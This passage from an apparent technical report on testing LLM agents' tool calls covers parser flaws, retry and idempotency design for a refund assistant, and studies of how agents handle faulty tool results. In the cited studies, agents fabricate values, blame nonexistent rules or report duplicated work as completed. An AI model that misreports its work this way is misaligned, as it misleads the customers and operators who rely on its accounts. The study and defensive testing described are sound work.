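| Test | Valid output, prompt only → enforced | Correct, prompt only → enforced |
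|---|---|---|
| Ray: three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, short puzzles | 61.5% → 100.0% | 19.7% → 11.0% |
| Ray: one model of 3 billion parameters, short puzzles | 82.6% → 98.9% | 39.0% → 23.7% |
| Ray: one model of 1.5 billion parameters, calendar bookings | 100.0% → 100.0% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Geng and colleagues: 8 billion parameters, school arithmetic, Guidance | not measured | 80.1% → 83.8% |
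| Singh and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash, meeting transcripts | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Singh and colleagues: GPT-5.4, meeting transcripts | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |

The results most likely differ because only one of the schemas gave the model room to reason. In Ray's puzzle tests, the enforced schema had space only for the answer, whereas Geng and colleagues put a "reasoning" field before it. When Ray added such a field in a smaller trial, accuracy was 36.5 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for prompting alone. Accuracy reached 40.7 percent when the model solved the problem in free text and the answer was then formatted. Model size probably matters too, but nobody has yet run the same test across a wide range of sizes.

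The calendar result is the most striking and perhaps the least general. Of 104 failures under the enforced schema, 102 got only the meeting's duration wrong. In one, the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, which was valid under the schema. Errors this concentrated in one field suggest a problem with how that model and engine produce the duration, rather than a general loss of reasoning. Ray repeated only the puzzle test on a second engine.

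The puzzle results are a more dependable warning that enforcing a schema can hide errors. Per 1,000 replies, prompting alone produced 120 that were valid and correct, 495 that were valid but wrong, and 385 that failed the schema. Enforcement produced 110 that were valid and correct, 889 that were valid but wrong, and almost none that failed. The number of usable answers hardly changed, but hundreds of schema failures were replaced by wrong answers that pass validation. A team that monitors only parse errors would mistake this for a large improvement.

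### Testing the parser

Generated inputs can expose defects that a handful of bad samples would miss, since those samples test only the defects somebody thought of. A program writes thousands of tool calls from the schema, damages some of them, and checks properties that must hold for every input, regardless of the correct answer. The tests should combine random values with values known to cause errors. For example, Python's standard JSON reader accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), which the JSON standard forbids. A rule that rejects amounts above 500 lets `NaN` through because `NaN > 500` is false.

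Useful properties for the refund parser include:

- **Truncation.** The refund call `{"tool": "issue_refund", "order_id": "7731", "amount": 48.00}` is 61 characters long. The parser must reject all 60 shorter beginnings of it.
- **Streaming.** Splitting the call in two at any of its 60 internal positions must give the same result as sending it whole, and no action may start before the last character.
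- **Round trip.** Writing out a parsed call and parsing it again must give the same call.
- **Time.** Parsing must finish within a fixed limit. GitLab (2025) describes a vLLM parser that broke this rule. It looked for tool calls with so complicated a search pattern that an attacker could make the service slow or unavailable.
- **Containment.** After a bad request, the next customer's request must still work. OSV's *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers an input-checking flaw that crashed vLLM's worker processes, so that everyone using the server received errors.

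Like Ballista's test for crashes and hangs, these checks can't show that the amount is right. The calendar booking for 180 minutes would pass all of them.

Testers can also compare two parsers on the same text. Any disagreement is worth investigating, even if the tester doesn't yet know which parser is wrong. The comparison should use the parsers that read the message in production. Large numbers are a common source of trouble. If the order number 9007199254740993 is sent as a JSON number, Python reads it exactly, but JavaScript rounds it to 9007199254740992, which may be another customer's order.

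### One refund, two amounts

Duplicate keys cause the most expensive disagreement for the refund assistant. The model writes:

```
{"tool": "issue_refund", "order_id": "7731", "amount": 48, "amount": 4800}
```

A model could repeat a key in a JSON object by accident. If a shop's instructions mention both dollars and cents, for example, the model may write a 48-dollar refund twice under the same key, once as 48 and once as 4800. The current JSON standard, RFC 8259, says that keys should be unique and warns that software behaves unpredictably when they aren't. Many parsers keep the last value, some keep the first, and others report an error.

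Suppose the fraud check uses a fast reader that searches for "amount" and stops at the first match. It reads 48 and approves the refund. The software that carries out the call uses Python's standard reader, which keeps the last value, so it requests $4800 from the refund API. The shop pays a hundred times too much even though each component works as its programmers intended.

A schema validator doesn't help if it runs after parsing, because the parser has already discarded one of the amounts and the validator receives an ordinary object with a single number in it. Geng et al. and Singh et al. both used a Python library that works on parsed objects to measure compliance, so they would probably have counted this call as valid.

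A tester can find the problem by sending the same text through both readers and comparing the order number, tool name and amount that each extracts. The test should include both orders of the two values, because the error is harmless when 4800 comes first and the fraud check reads the large amount. A more direct check is to reject repeated keys while parsing, which Python's reader can do with a small added function. It's also safer to parse the text once and give every later component the parsed result, so that the fraud check and the executor use the same values.

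### CVE-2025-9141: an argument that ran as code

CVE-2025-9141 was also a parser flaw, but its consequence was much worse than a wrong amount. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM's developers added a parser in July 2025 for tool calls from Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming tasks. The parser converted each argument from text to the type declared in the tool's definition. If the type was missing or unrecognized, the parser used `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code.

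According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), execution reached that line only if the operator had switched on tool calling and chosen the Qwen3-Coder parser, and a parameter's type was missing or unrecognized. Any logged-in user who could get the model to put code in such an argument could then run that code on the server.

The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. Wiz dates both the disclosure and the fix, version 0.10.1.1, to 20 August 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and classes the weakness as deserialization of untrusted data, which means turning received text into program objects without limiting what that text can do. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it "Important" instead of critical because an attacker needs a valid login. That requirement may reassure a company whose only users are its staff, but it might protect the refund assistant very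 little, because the shop's own software would log in and forward text from any customer.

The fallback was probably meant to help when a tool's author forgot to declare a type, since the parser could still turn "[1, 2]" into a list. In everyday use the defect would have looked minor. For example, an apartment number written "12-4" might arrive as 8, because Python does the subtraction. In the csh crash that Miller and colleagues found in 1989, an error routine likewise treated a user's text as instructions.

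Constrained decoding offers little protection here, since program code inside a text argument is still valid text and the schema was incomplete. The refund assistant's fraud check wouldn't help either, because the code runs while the parser is reading the call, before any request reaches the check or the refund API.

Ordinary tests could have caught the bug if they had varied the tool definitions as well as the arguments. A test generator can omit, misspell or invent a type, and the test can then check that the parser returns the argument as plain text or reports an error. The test environment should also report any attempt by the parser to evaluate code, start a program or open a network connection. Harmless text is enough for this check because it reaches the same line of code as an attack would. Python's `ast.literal_eval` reads simple values such as numbers and lists without running code.

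### Strict or lenient parsing

The case for lenient parsing goes back to the early Internet. In his 1980 specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Programs written by many different people had to communicate, and a receiver that tolerated small mistakes kept the connection working.

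Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that tolerating malformed input does damage over time. If receivers silently accept a mistake, the sender's developers never learn of it. Other programs come to depend on the mistake, and new ones have to copy it. Thomson and Schinazi recommend keeping specifications and software up to date and, where possible, treating unexpected input as an error so that somebody fixes the cause.

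vLLM's experience with Kimi K2 supports arguments for both strict and lenient parsing. The third fault in that case was an overly strict parser. The model sometimes labelled a call `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`. The parser looked for a full stop at which to split the label, found none and discarded the call, even though the tool's name was clear. In the refund assistant, the same fault would make an order lookup fail and annoy the customer without improving safety. But the odd labels were partly caused by the malformed prompts, and they became rarer once the engineer and the Kimi team had fixed those. A parser that silently accepted the labels would have helped to hide the fault in the prompts.

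Lenient repair becomes dangerous when it adds content the model didn't write. vllm-mlx's *qwen3_xml_tool_parser* documents a parser that converts argument types and closes tags the model left unfinished. If a call to refund 48 dollars stops after the first digit, such a parser could turn it into a valid call to refund 4 dollars, unless other code checks why the output stopped. Type conversion carries a similar risk, since a customer in Germany may write "48,00" and a converter that removes commas as thousands separators will read 4800.

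It therefore seems best to separate repairs that require a guess from those that don't. Removing the code-block markers that models often put around JSON requires no guess, because it doesn't change any values. Ignoring capitalization in a value from a fixed list, which Anthropic recommends, is also safe as long as no two entries differ only in capitals. Completing a number, choosing between duplicate keys or replacing an unknown tool with a similar one requires a guess about the intended call, and a parser should not make such guesses when the call involves a payment. After any repair, the parser should validate the call again and log what it changed, so that a sudden rise in repairs reveals a fault upstream.

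Strictness also causes fewer problems here than it did for Postel's programmers, because a model can rewrite a bad message on request, which a distant computer could not do. The parser returns the reason for the rejection, and the model tries again a few seconds later. The second attempt is safe because the parser hasn't forwarded anything, so no money has moved.

The retry needs its own test. For structured answers, the Strands Agents kit injects one failed attempt and lets the corrected one through, which shows whether the retry works at all. The tester should add a case in which every attempt fails, to check that the assistant stops after a fixed number of tries, pays nothing and tells the customer that it could not process the refund.

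## Tool errors, timeouts and repeated actions

An agent that receives an error can retry, switch to another tool, ask a person, or stop and report the failure. The right choice depends on whether the cause can go away on its own and whether the request may already have taken effect. Rewriting a call that the parser rejected is safe, but retrying one that the parser has already forwarded may repeat a payment.

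Status codes help identify why a request failed. In HTTP, the protocol behind most web APIs, codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed and may recover. Codes from 400 to 499 mean that the request is at fault, so sending it again unchanged usually won't help. But a request rejected with code 429, "too many requests", can succeed later. According to Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, so can a request that fails while a system is still copying new data between its servers.

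| Fault | Sound response | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable (503) | Pause and retry a few times, then stop and report | One run in which the third attempt works, one in which none does |
| Too many requests (429) | Wait as long as the reply asks, then retry | Ask for 20 seconds and check when the next request arrives |
| Expired credentials (401) | Stop and ask an operator to renew them | Reject every call, count the attempts, and check that the agent tries no other login |
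| Removed tool | Fetch the current tool list, use a permitted equivalent, or stop | Withdraw the order lookup halfway through a task |
| Renamed parameter (400) | Correct the call from the new schema and retry once | Rename `amount` to `amount_cents` and check that the agent sends 4800 |
| Timeout on a lookup | Retry | Delay the reply past the time limit |
| Timeout or error 500 on a payment | Treat the outcome as unknown | Let the fake API pay, then discard its reply |

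As with rejected tool calls, tests should pair each temporary fault with a permanent one, to show whether the agent ever stops retrying. In the MCP fault study, Iannillo and colleagues examined the reasoning that agents wrote after a failure and found none that distinguished a permanent error from a temporary one. One agent got access-denied errors from all three of its tools, noted that it could stop, and then kept trying until it ran out of turns. Agents called the same failing tool three or more times in a row in only 38 of the 450 runs with faults switched on. The longest such loop was 12 calls.

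### The refund that goes out twice

The last row of the table is the dangerous one:

1. The assistant asks the refund API to pay 48 dollars.
2. The API pays and sends a confirmation.
3. The network loses the confirmation, and the assistant's side times out.
4. The assistant sends the request again.
5. The API treats it as a new refund and pays another 48 dollars.

Ordinary retry code can repeat a payment to a customer even when the model makes no mistake. A code sample from AWS retries after a "too many requests" error and after a gateway timeout. This is fine for looking up an order, but it can duplicate a payment if the API can't detect repeated requests. A retry is safe if the network refuses the connection because, as AWS points out, the server can't have received the request.

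The obvious precaution is a read-back, a fresh query of the stored state, before any second attempt. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works. Nine models carried out office tasks on six simulated services while the services failed in twelve ways, and a ledger recorded every action that really took effect. For the six strongest models the results were:

| What really happened | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate action |
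|---|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Action done | Error 500 | 8% |
| Request still on its way, arriving 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

Strong models almost always checked whether a timed-out action had taken effect before repeating it, so lost replies did little harm. But if the original request is still on its way when the agent checks, the agent finds nothing and tries again, and both requests take effect.

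Li proves that no amount of checking removes this risk. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within ten minutes when the original request is lost. It must then send a second request within those ten minutes. If the original is instead delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, every check until then returns the same answer as if it had been lost, so the agent still sends the second request and the shop pays twice. Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. With the 90-second delay, waiting two minutes before checking raised the share of runs with no missing or duplicate action to 99 percent. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, the share was only 84 percent even with an hour's wait.

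A proxy can test this case by holding the first refund request for two minutes, returning a timeout, and then delivering the request. The tester has to count payments in the fake API's records, since agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of Li's runs with a duplicate. The test instructions should also match the ones in production. Li's instructions included a sentence requiring every action to happen exactly once, and removing it raised duplicates from 12 to 22 percent on faults that a check could resolve.

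The duplicates in Li's sandbox came mostly from emails, tickets, posts and software releases. Refunds added none, because a repeated refund has no further effect there. A tester can easily check whether a real refund API behaves the same way by sending the same refund twice to its test version.

### Idempotency keys, step by step

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether the caller requests it once or several times. An idempotency key gives a payment this property by labelling all attempts at the same refund:

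1. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates a key, such as `refund-7731-kettle`, and stores it.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The API looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the API records it and pays, as a single step that no other request can interrupt.
4. The API stores the result next to the key.
5. If the reply gets lost, the software sends the same request with the same key.
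6. The API finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

If the original request arrives after the retry, it doesn't cause a second payment, because the API pays on whichever request arrives first and returns the stored result for the other. The API must keep the idempotency key for longer than any retry could take, and it should reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount.

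When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98 percent of runs and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In the late-arrival tests, agents repeated a request with its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The API processes a request with a changed key as a new refund.

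This mistake comes easily to a model, since it composes each request afresh. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, have code compute the key instead, as

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket),

where a hash is a short fingerprint of the data and a time bucket is a period such as one hour. But the model still writes the payload. If it gives the reason for the refund as "arrived cracked" on the first attempt and "cracked on arrival" on the second, the fingerprints differ and the shop pays twice. A retry just after the hour also gets a new key. The opposite error is possible too, because two identical kettles in one order could produce the same key, and the API would then ignore the second genuine refund.

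It seems safer for the software to create the key when the shop approves the refund, store it with that refund's record, and attach it to every attempt, replacing any key the model supplies. Li similarly recommends one fixed key per intended action. The key shouldn't depend on the conversation, because a customer who sees no money may open a new chat and ask again, and a customer who has already received the refund can do the same to get a second one. A good test therefore discards the confirmation and repeats the request from a second chat.

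Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a precise rule for when a retry is justified:

retry allowed = (the original, valid key protects it) or (in every case that fits the evidence, the first attempt has ended and had no effect).

Applied to a refund, with a status check that returns "not found", the rule leads to these numbers of payments:

| Agent's choice | First request never ran | Still on its way | Paid, but not yet visible |
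|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with another key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the refund unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues then gave three GPT-5.6 models the original key together with an irrelevant one. Sol and Terra reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every wording. Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the irrelevant key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna used the wrong key 11 times and gave up 19 times. A test that simulates only requests that never ran would have passed all 11 wrong choices, because each would have produced exactly one action. The study used four software chores with a single decision each, and the models' reasoning was switched off, so the counts don't predict a failure rate for refunds. They do suggest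 leaving the choice of key to code rather than the model.

Some APIs don't accept idempotency keys. For these, Mansoor and colleagues allow a retry only after a check has failed to find the original action, and they describe the remaining risk of duplicates as small. But in Li's late-arrival tests, software that checked before every repeat still left duplicates in 62 percent of runs. If a payment without a key times out and its outcome is unclear, the case should go to a member of staff.

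### Twenty-seven requests for one refund

Several parts of a system may retry without informing each other. In the refund assistant, the library that sends web requests might try three times, the gateway that forwards traffic might run that library three times, and the agent might call the tool three times. If the payment company is down, one refund produces

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

The Amazon Builders' Library calculates that load grows 243 times when five layers each make three attempts. Retry settings are easy to misread, because "three retries" often means three more after the first attempt. That makes four attempts per layer, so three layers would produce 64 requests.

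Most of these attempts are invisible to the model. When Li added a common kind of automatic retry beneath four models, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. If a reply was lost, the software repeated the action before the model could check anything. Retries also use up the caller's quota. tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that reaches its rate limit, retries, and spends the rest of the session competing with itself for quota.

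The usual advice is to retry in only one layer, but sources differ on which. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests a limit of zero or one for services low in the stack, leaving the rest to higher layers. The example on tianpan.co puts all three retries in the client library and none in the gateway or the agent. For a refund, the best place to retry is probably the code that stores the idempotency key. The web library below that code may not have access to the key, and the model above it may change the request. A tester can check this by making the fake refund API fail permanently, approving one refund, and counting the requests and distinct keys the API receives.

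### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Retries can make a slow service fail completely. For example, an overloaded refund API responds late, callers time out and retry, and the extra requests slow it further. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* uses the term "cascading failure" for a failure that grows through this kind of positive feedback.

Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, up to a fixed maximum. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait, so that callers that failed together don't all retry at once. Ordinary code should do the waiting, because a model can't pause between calls unless it has a tool for that. The wait can also depend on the error. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes software that waits longer after a rate limit than after a network timeout.

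Backoff spreads retries out over time, and a retry budget limits their number. AWS's software keeps a store of tokens, uses some for each retry, and regains them when requests succeed. Suppose 1,000 refunds are waiting when the payment company's service goes down, and the code may retry each one twice. During the outage, the code could send 2,000 extra requests without a budget, but only 100 with a budget of 100 tokens at one per retry.

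A circuit breaker goes further and blocks all calls to a service once failures pass a threshold. Callers get an immediate error instead of waiting for a timeout, and the load on the failing service drops. Brooker, in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, objects that this can widen an outage. He imagines a database that stores customers A to H, I to R and S to Z on separate machines. If the first machine is overloaded and the breaker trips, it also cuts off customers I to Z, whose data is on machines that still work. If the breaker doesn't trip, it has no effect. Amazon Builders' Library adds that breakers are hard to test and can lengthen recovery, and prefers token budgets.

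The objection applies to refunds whenever an outage is partial, as when payments to one card network fail and the breaker stops all refunds. A separate breaker for each card network would help, but only if the shop knows how the payment company divides its systems, and callers often don't. A test can make one network's refunds fail, count how many refunds on other networks the breaker blocks, and time the recovery. It should also check which errors count towards the threshold. If errors from invalid order numbers count, one customer could stop everyone's refunds by sending a batch of invalid requests.

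### What ReliabilityBench measures

Published success rates for loud faults depend heavily on how the test handles a timeout. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines three conditions in one measure, R(k, ε, λ). This is the average probability that an agent completes a task in all k repeated runs when the request's wording is altered to degree ε and tool faults occur at intensity λ. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each run scores 0.81 for k = 2 if the runs are independent.

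Gupta ran 1,280 trials on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with k = 2 and λ at 0 or 0.2. With λ at 0.2, the standard settings put a fault on 17.5 percent of calls. Half of these faults are timeouts and temporary rate limits, and the rest are partial replies, changed formats and stale data. In separate trials with one kind of fault at a time, agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.75 percent) and 79 of 80 with timeouts (98.75 percent), compared with 77 of 80 for the mixture (96.25 percent). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and reports that agents gave up instead of waiting. But with so few runs, a gap as wide as the one between rate limits and timeouts would arise by chance about one time in five, even if the two faults were equally harmful.

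The benchmark also compares two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model critiques its failed attempts. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9 percent). Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3 percent) and made more extra calls per fault. Reflection may add unnecessary reasoning about faults that a plain retry would fix, but the sample is too small to be sure.

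A more serious limitation is that Gupta's injector, like the Strands kit's, returns a timeout error without running the tool, so agents never face a timeout on an action that was actually completed. The 98.75 percent figure shows that agents retry, but not whether they would pay a customer twice.

### Whether a larger model copes better

In their MCP fault study, subtitled *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*, Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions (no proxy, a passive proxy and active faults). They did this for every combination of three agent stacks (the software that runs the agent's loop) and two models, for a total of 1,350 runs. The stacks were MCP-Bench's planning loop, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain. The models were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

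To compare the models, each score with faults was divided by the matching score without faults. The larger model's ratio was 0.009 lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from −0.39 to 0.37. The average score with faults was only about 0.40 of the score without, so the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm from size. The larger model also finished fewer runs with faults, 91.1 against 95.6 percent, but it had finished slightly fewer without them too, and almost all the unfinished runs had hit the time limit.

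The study's design made it hard for a better model to stand out. Both models scored about the same on clean runs, 8.37 and 8.13 out of 10. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent, so retrying almost never worked. An agent that correctly told the user a map search was unavailable and offered another approach scored zero. The study mostly measures how much an agent can achieve when its tools stay broken, and the finding is plausible for that situation.

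In Li's tests of ambiguous timeouts, GPT-5.4 mini and a small Microsoft model repeated an action after a lost reply in 18 percent of runs, against 0.5 percent for the stronger models. Across all the faults that a check could resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53 percent of the explained variation in duplicates. For requests that arrived late or twice, the choice of model accounted for 8 percent, and the service's own rules, mainly whether the service accepted idempotency keys, accounted for 81 percent. Some models therefore handled recoverable faults much better than others, but the models differed in training and age as well as size, so the results don't show that size itself helps.

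The two studies also disagree about the agent stack. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that it matters more than model size, because scores fell least with LangChain. Their evidence is weak. The p-values were 0.048 and 0.074 before any correction for multiple tests, and the planning loop made more calls, so it encountered more faults. Li found similar duplicate rates, between 26 and 30 percent, in three commercial stacks and a minimal one. A shop that changes its model should therefore repeat the lost-reply test, where models differ most. The result of the late-arrival test is more likely to change when the refund API changes.

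## Tool results that look valid but are wrong

Unlike an error message, a wrong result that looks valid gives an agent no obvious reason to retry or look elsewhere. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with a deliberately broken calculator.

One study gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with incorrect calculator results. It altered each correct result by changing a digit (25 to 21), adding or removing digits (25 to 205) or flipping the sign (25 to −25). Accuracy fell as much as 47 percent below the models' accuracy without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

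The models did better when they only had to accept or reject a result. GPT-4 judged 92 percent of results correctly when half were right and half were wrong, but it answered only 76 percent of the sums correctly when it had to work with the broken calculator. So a model may be able to spot an error when asked to check for one and still pass it on in the middle of a task.

Whether a model rejected a result depended more on how many characters had changed than on how much the value had changed. A tester who always turns 48 into 4,800 will therefore probably measure a higher detection rate than one who turns 48 into 49. Rejections also dropped sharply once the correct answer exceeded a million.

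All five models are now well out of date, and the calculator was a generous test in one respect, since a model can redo a sum itself but can't work out what a customer paid for a kettle. Sun and colleagues also collected mistakes that arose on their own in the software of a simulated household robot, such as labelling a tomato as an apple. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were only moderately good at spotting these. Their best F1 scores, which reflect both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100.

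### Building a quiet fault

The tester starts from a correct reply, keeps its status, field names and types, and changes the content. For the refund assistant, four such faults might look like this:

| Fault | True situation | Reply that the agent receives | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated list | Two past refunds on this order | The first refund only | A total that doesn't match the list |
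| Stale value | The shop paid a refund an hour ago | Yesterday's record, with no refund | The record's timestamp |
| Swapped fields | `"paid": 48, "list_price": 60` | `"paid": 60, "list_price": 48` | The payment history |
| False success | No money has moved | `"status": "paid"` and a refund number | A read-back of the refund |

The injected fault has to change the correct answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected partial results into 307 runs, but in 84 of them the fault changed nothing, for example because the real result had only one row. A log that records only whether the fault fired would count all 307 runs as affected. It is better to compare the tool's replies before and after the change, and to check that the correct refund differs too. Deleting a refund that belongs to another order, for instance, changes the reply but not what the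 assistant should do.

The new value should also be believable. Kraishan moved numbers by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Changing the kettle's price by that much could give 67.20 dollars, which the shop may never have charged. A real stale cache would return an old price from the shop's catalogue, so old catalogue prices make better test values.

Before the run, the tester should determine whether the agent can discover the fault. If every record it can query contains the same wrong price, the run tests only whether something else in the system stops the payment. Counting such runs in the detection rate would lower the model's score for errors it could not have detected.

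The fake refund API creates a false success by returning "paid" and a refund number without writing anything to its ledger. The assistant's closing message can't show whether it handled this correctly, because a correct run can also end with "your refund has been paid". The tester has to look in the trace for a call that reads the refund back, and then check the ledger. Kraishan's altered replies don't cover this case, because the stored data always matched what a successful call would have left.

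### How often agents notice

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Kraishan gave a language model each tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether the trial contained a fault. The model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
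|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result, no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The kind of error made almost no difference to detection. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters all had detection rates between 91 and 92 percent, although each requires a different response. Timing doesn't explain the gap between timeouts and altered values either, since both occurred at a median of step 2.

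The last row changes how the middle one should be read. Agents complained about more than a quarter of results that were fine, so some of their reactions to altered values were presumably false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. If false alarms are equally common with and without a fault, the share of altered values that agents noticed because of the alteration is roughly

(0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268) = 0.44.

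The same calculation for explicit errors gives 0.88. These estimates are rough, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 58.8 percent is wide, from 45.7 to 71.2. But the estimates suggest that agents really caught fewer than half of the wrong values.

The wrong values seemed to have little effect on stored data. Agents reached the same final database state as in a clean run in 60.4 percent of trials with an altered value, close to the 63.3 percent agreement between two clean runs. This comparison misses cases where an agent repeats a wrong value to the user without changing the database. It would detect a refund of the wrong amount, for example, but not an assistant that told a customer the wrong price for her kettle.

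Noticing a problem didn't clearly lead to recovery either. Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of trials where they treated the result as a problem and 55.7 percent of trials where they didn't. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested models on tasks where recovery was impossible. They asked the model for a specific value, such as an account balance, that only one tool could supply, and made that tool return something unusable every time the model called it. The only good answer was to report the failure. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's reply didn't support, or declined and blamed a rule that didn't exist.

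| Reply from the tool | Status in the reply | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| No field for the requested value | ok | 14.0% |
| No data at all | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The contrast between "error" and "ok" is even sharper here than in Kraishan's trials. But strict labels inflate the highest figures, because they count an answer such as "the current balance is #Zx!!" as a fabrication, although most customers would see at once that something had gone wrong. The rates also come from one small 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on 86 questions per type of failure. Sethi and colleagues found the same problem in three other models, none of them a leading one.

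### Partial data and confident answers

When a reply is cut off before the value, the model has nothing to report, which is probably why this fault caused so few dishonest answers. But the model can still calculate an answer from a reply that has lost half its rows. In an example from Kaynar and colleagues, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the rows it had received, when the correct total was $48,750.

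They tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had a known answer and a second way to reach it, and they introduced a fault into one chosen call. They sorted the final answers into three groups: correct answers, reached by any valid route; honest failures, where the agent reported that it could not obtain the result or gave no result; and fabrications, where the agent stated as fact a result that its tools had not correctly supplied.

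| Agent | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All 2,100 runs | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Half of these runs come from Llama 3.1 models released in 2024, which lower the average for correct answers. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and only DeepSeek-V4 is from 2026.

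Agents fabricated in 38.3 percent of runs with partial data, by far the highest rate for any fault. The next highest was 16.4 percent, for malformed output. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3 percent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 percent. The rate for partial data may be too low, because it includes 84 runs in which the fault changed nothing and some in which it never fired. If the about 124 runs that ended in fabrication were all among the 223 in which the data changed, the rate for those runs would be 56 percent.

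Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the choice of model does. Their evidence for this ranking is modest, since fault type explains 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8 percent, leaving most of it unexplained. The choice of model can still matter, because Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4, although both recovered at similar rates.

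A separate experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the content of the reply matters. They kept the tasks, the faulty call and the fault's duration the same, and varied only the reply.

| What the faulty call returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
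| A statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The rate of honest failures barely changed between conditions. Partial data mainly replaced correct answers with fabrications. The most likely explanation is that every task included a second route to the answer. Agents that received a refusal had to look for another source, while agents that received half the rows had no reason to look. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, while the smallest Llama model fabricated in 37 percent of runs with partial data and 33 percent with a refusal.

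Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it appears and builds its answer on it. They contrast this with the idea that agents fabricate under pressure after many failed attempts. When a call failed visibly and permanently, agents that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that repeated it once or never. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because partial data produces no visible failure to retry, so every run with partial data falls in the low-retry group and raises its rate.

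The runs with partial or malformed data provide more direct evidence. In 91 percent of them, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, but they may still have doubted the result and checked it against another file. Only 27.8 percent of these runs ended in fabrication, so agents can't have silently accepted the bad data in all of them. To distinguish silent acceptance from checking, a tester would have to search the trace for any later call that could have exposed the missing rows.

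### Does reasoning help?

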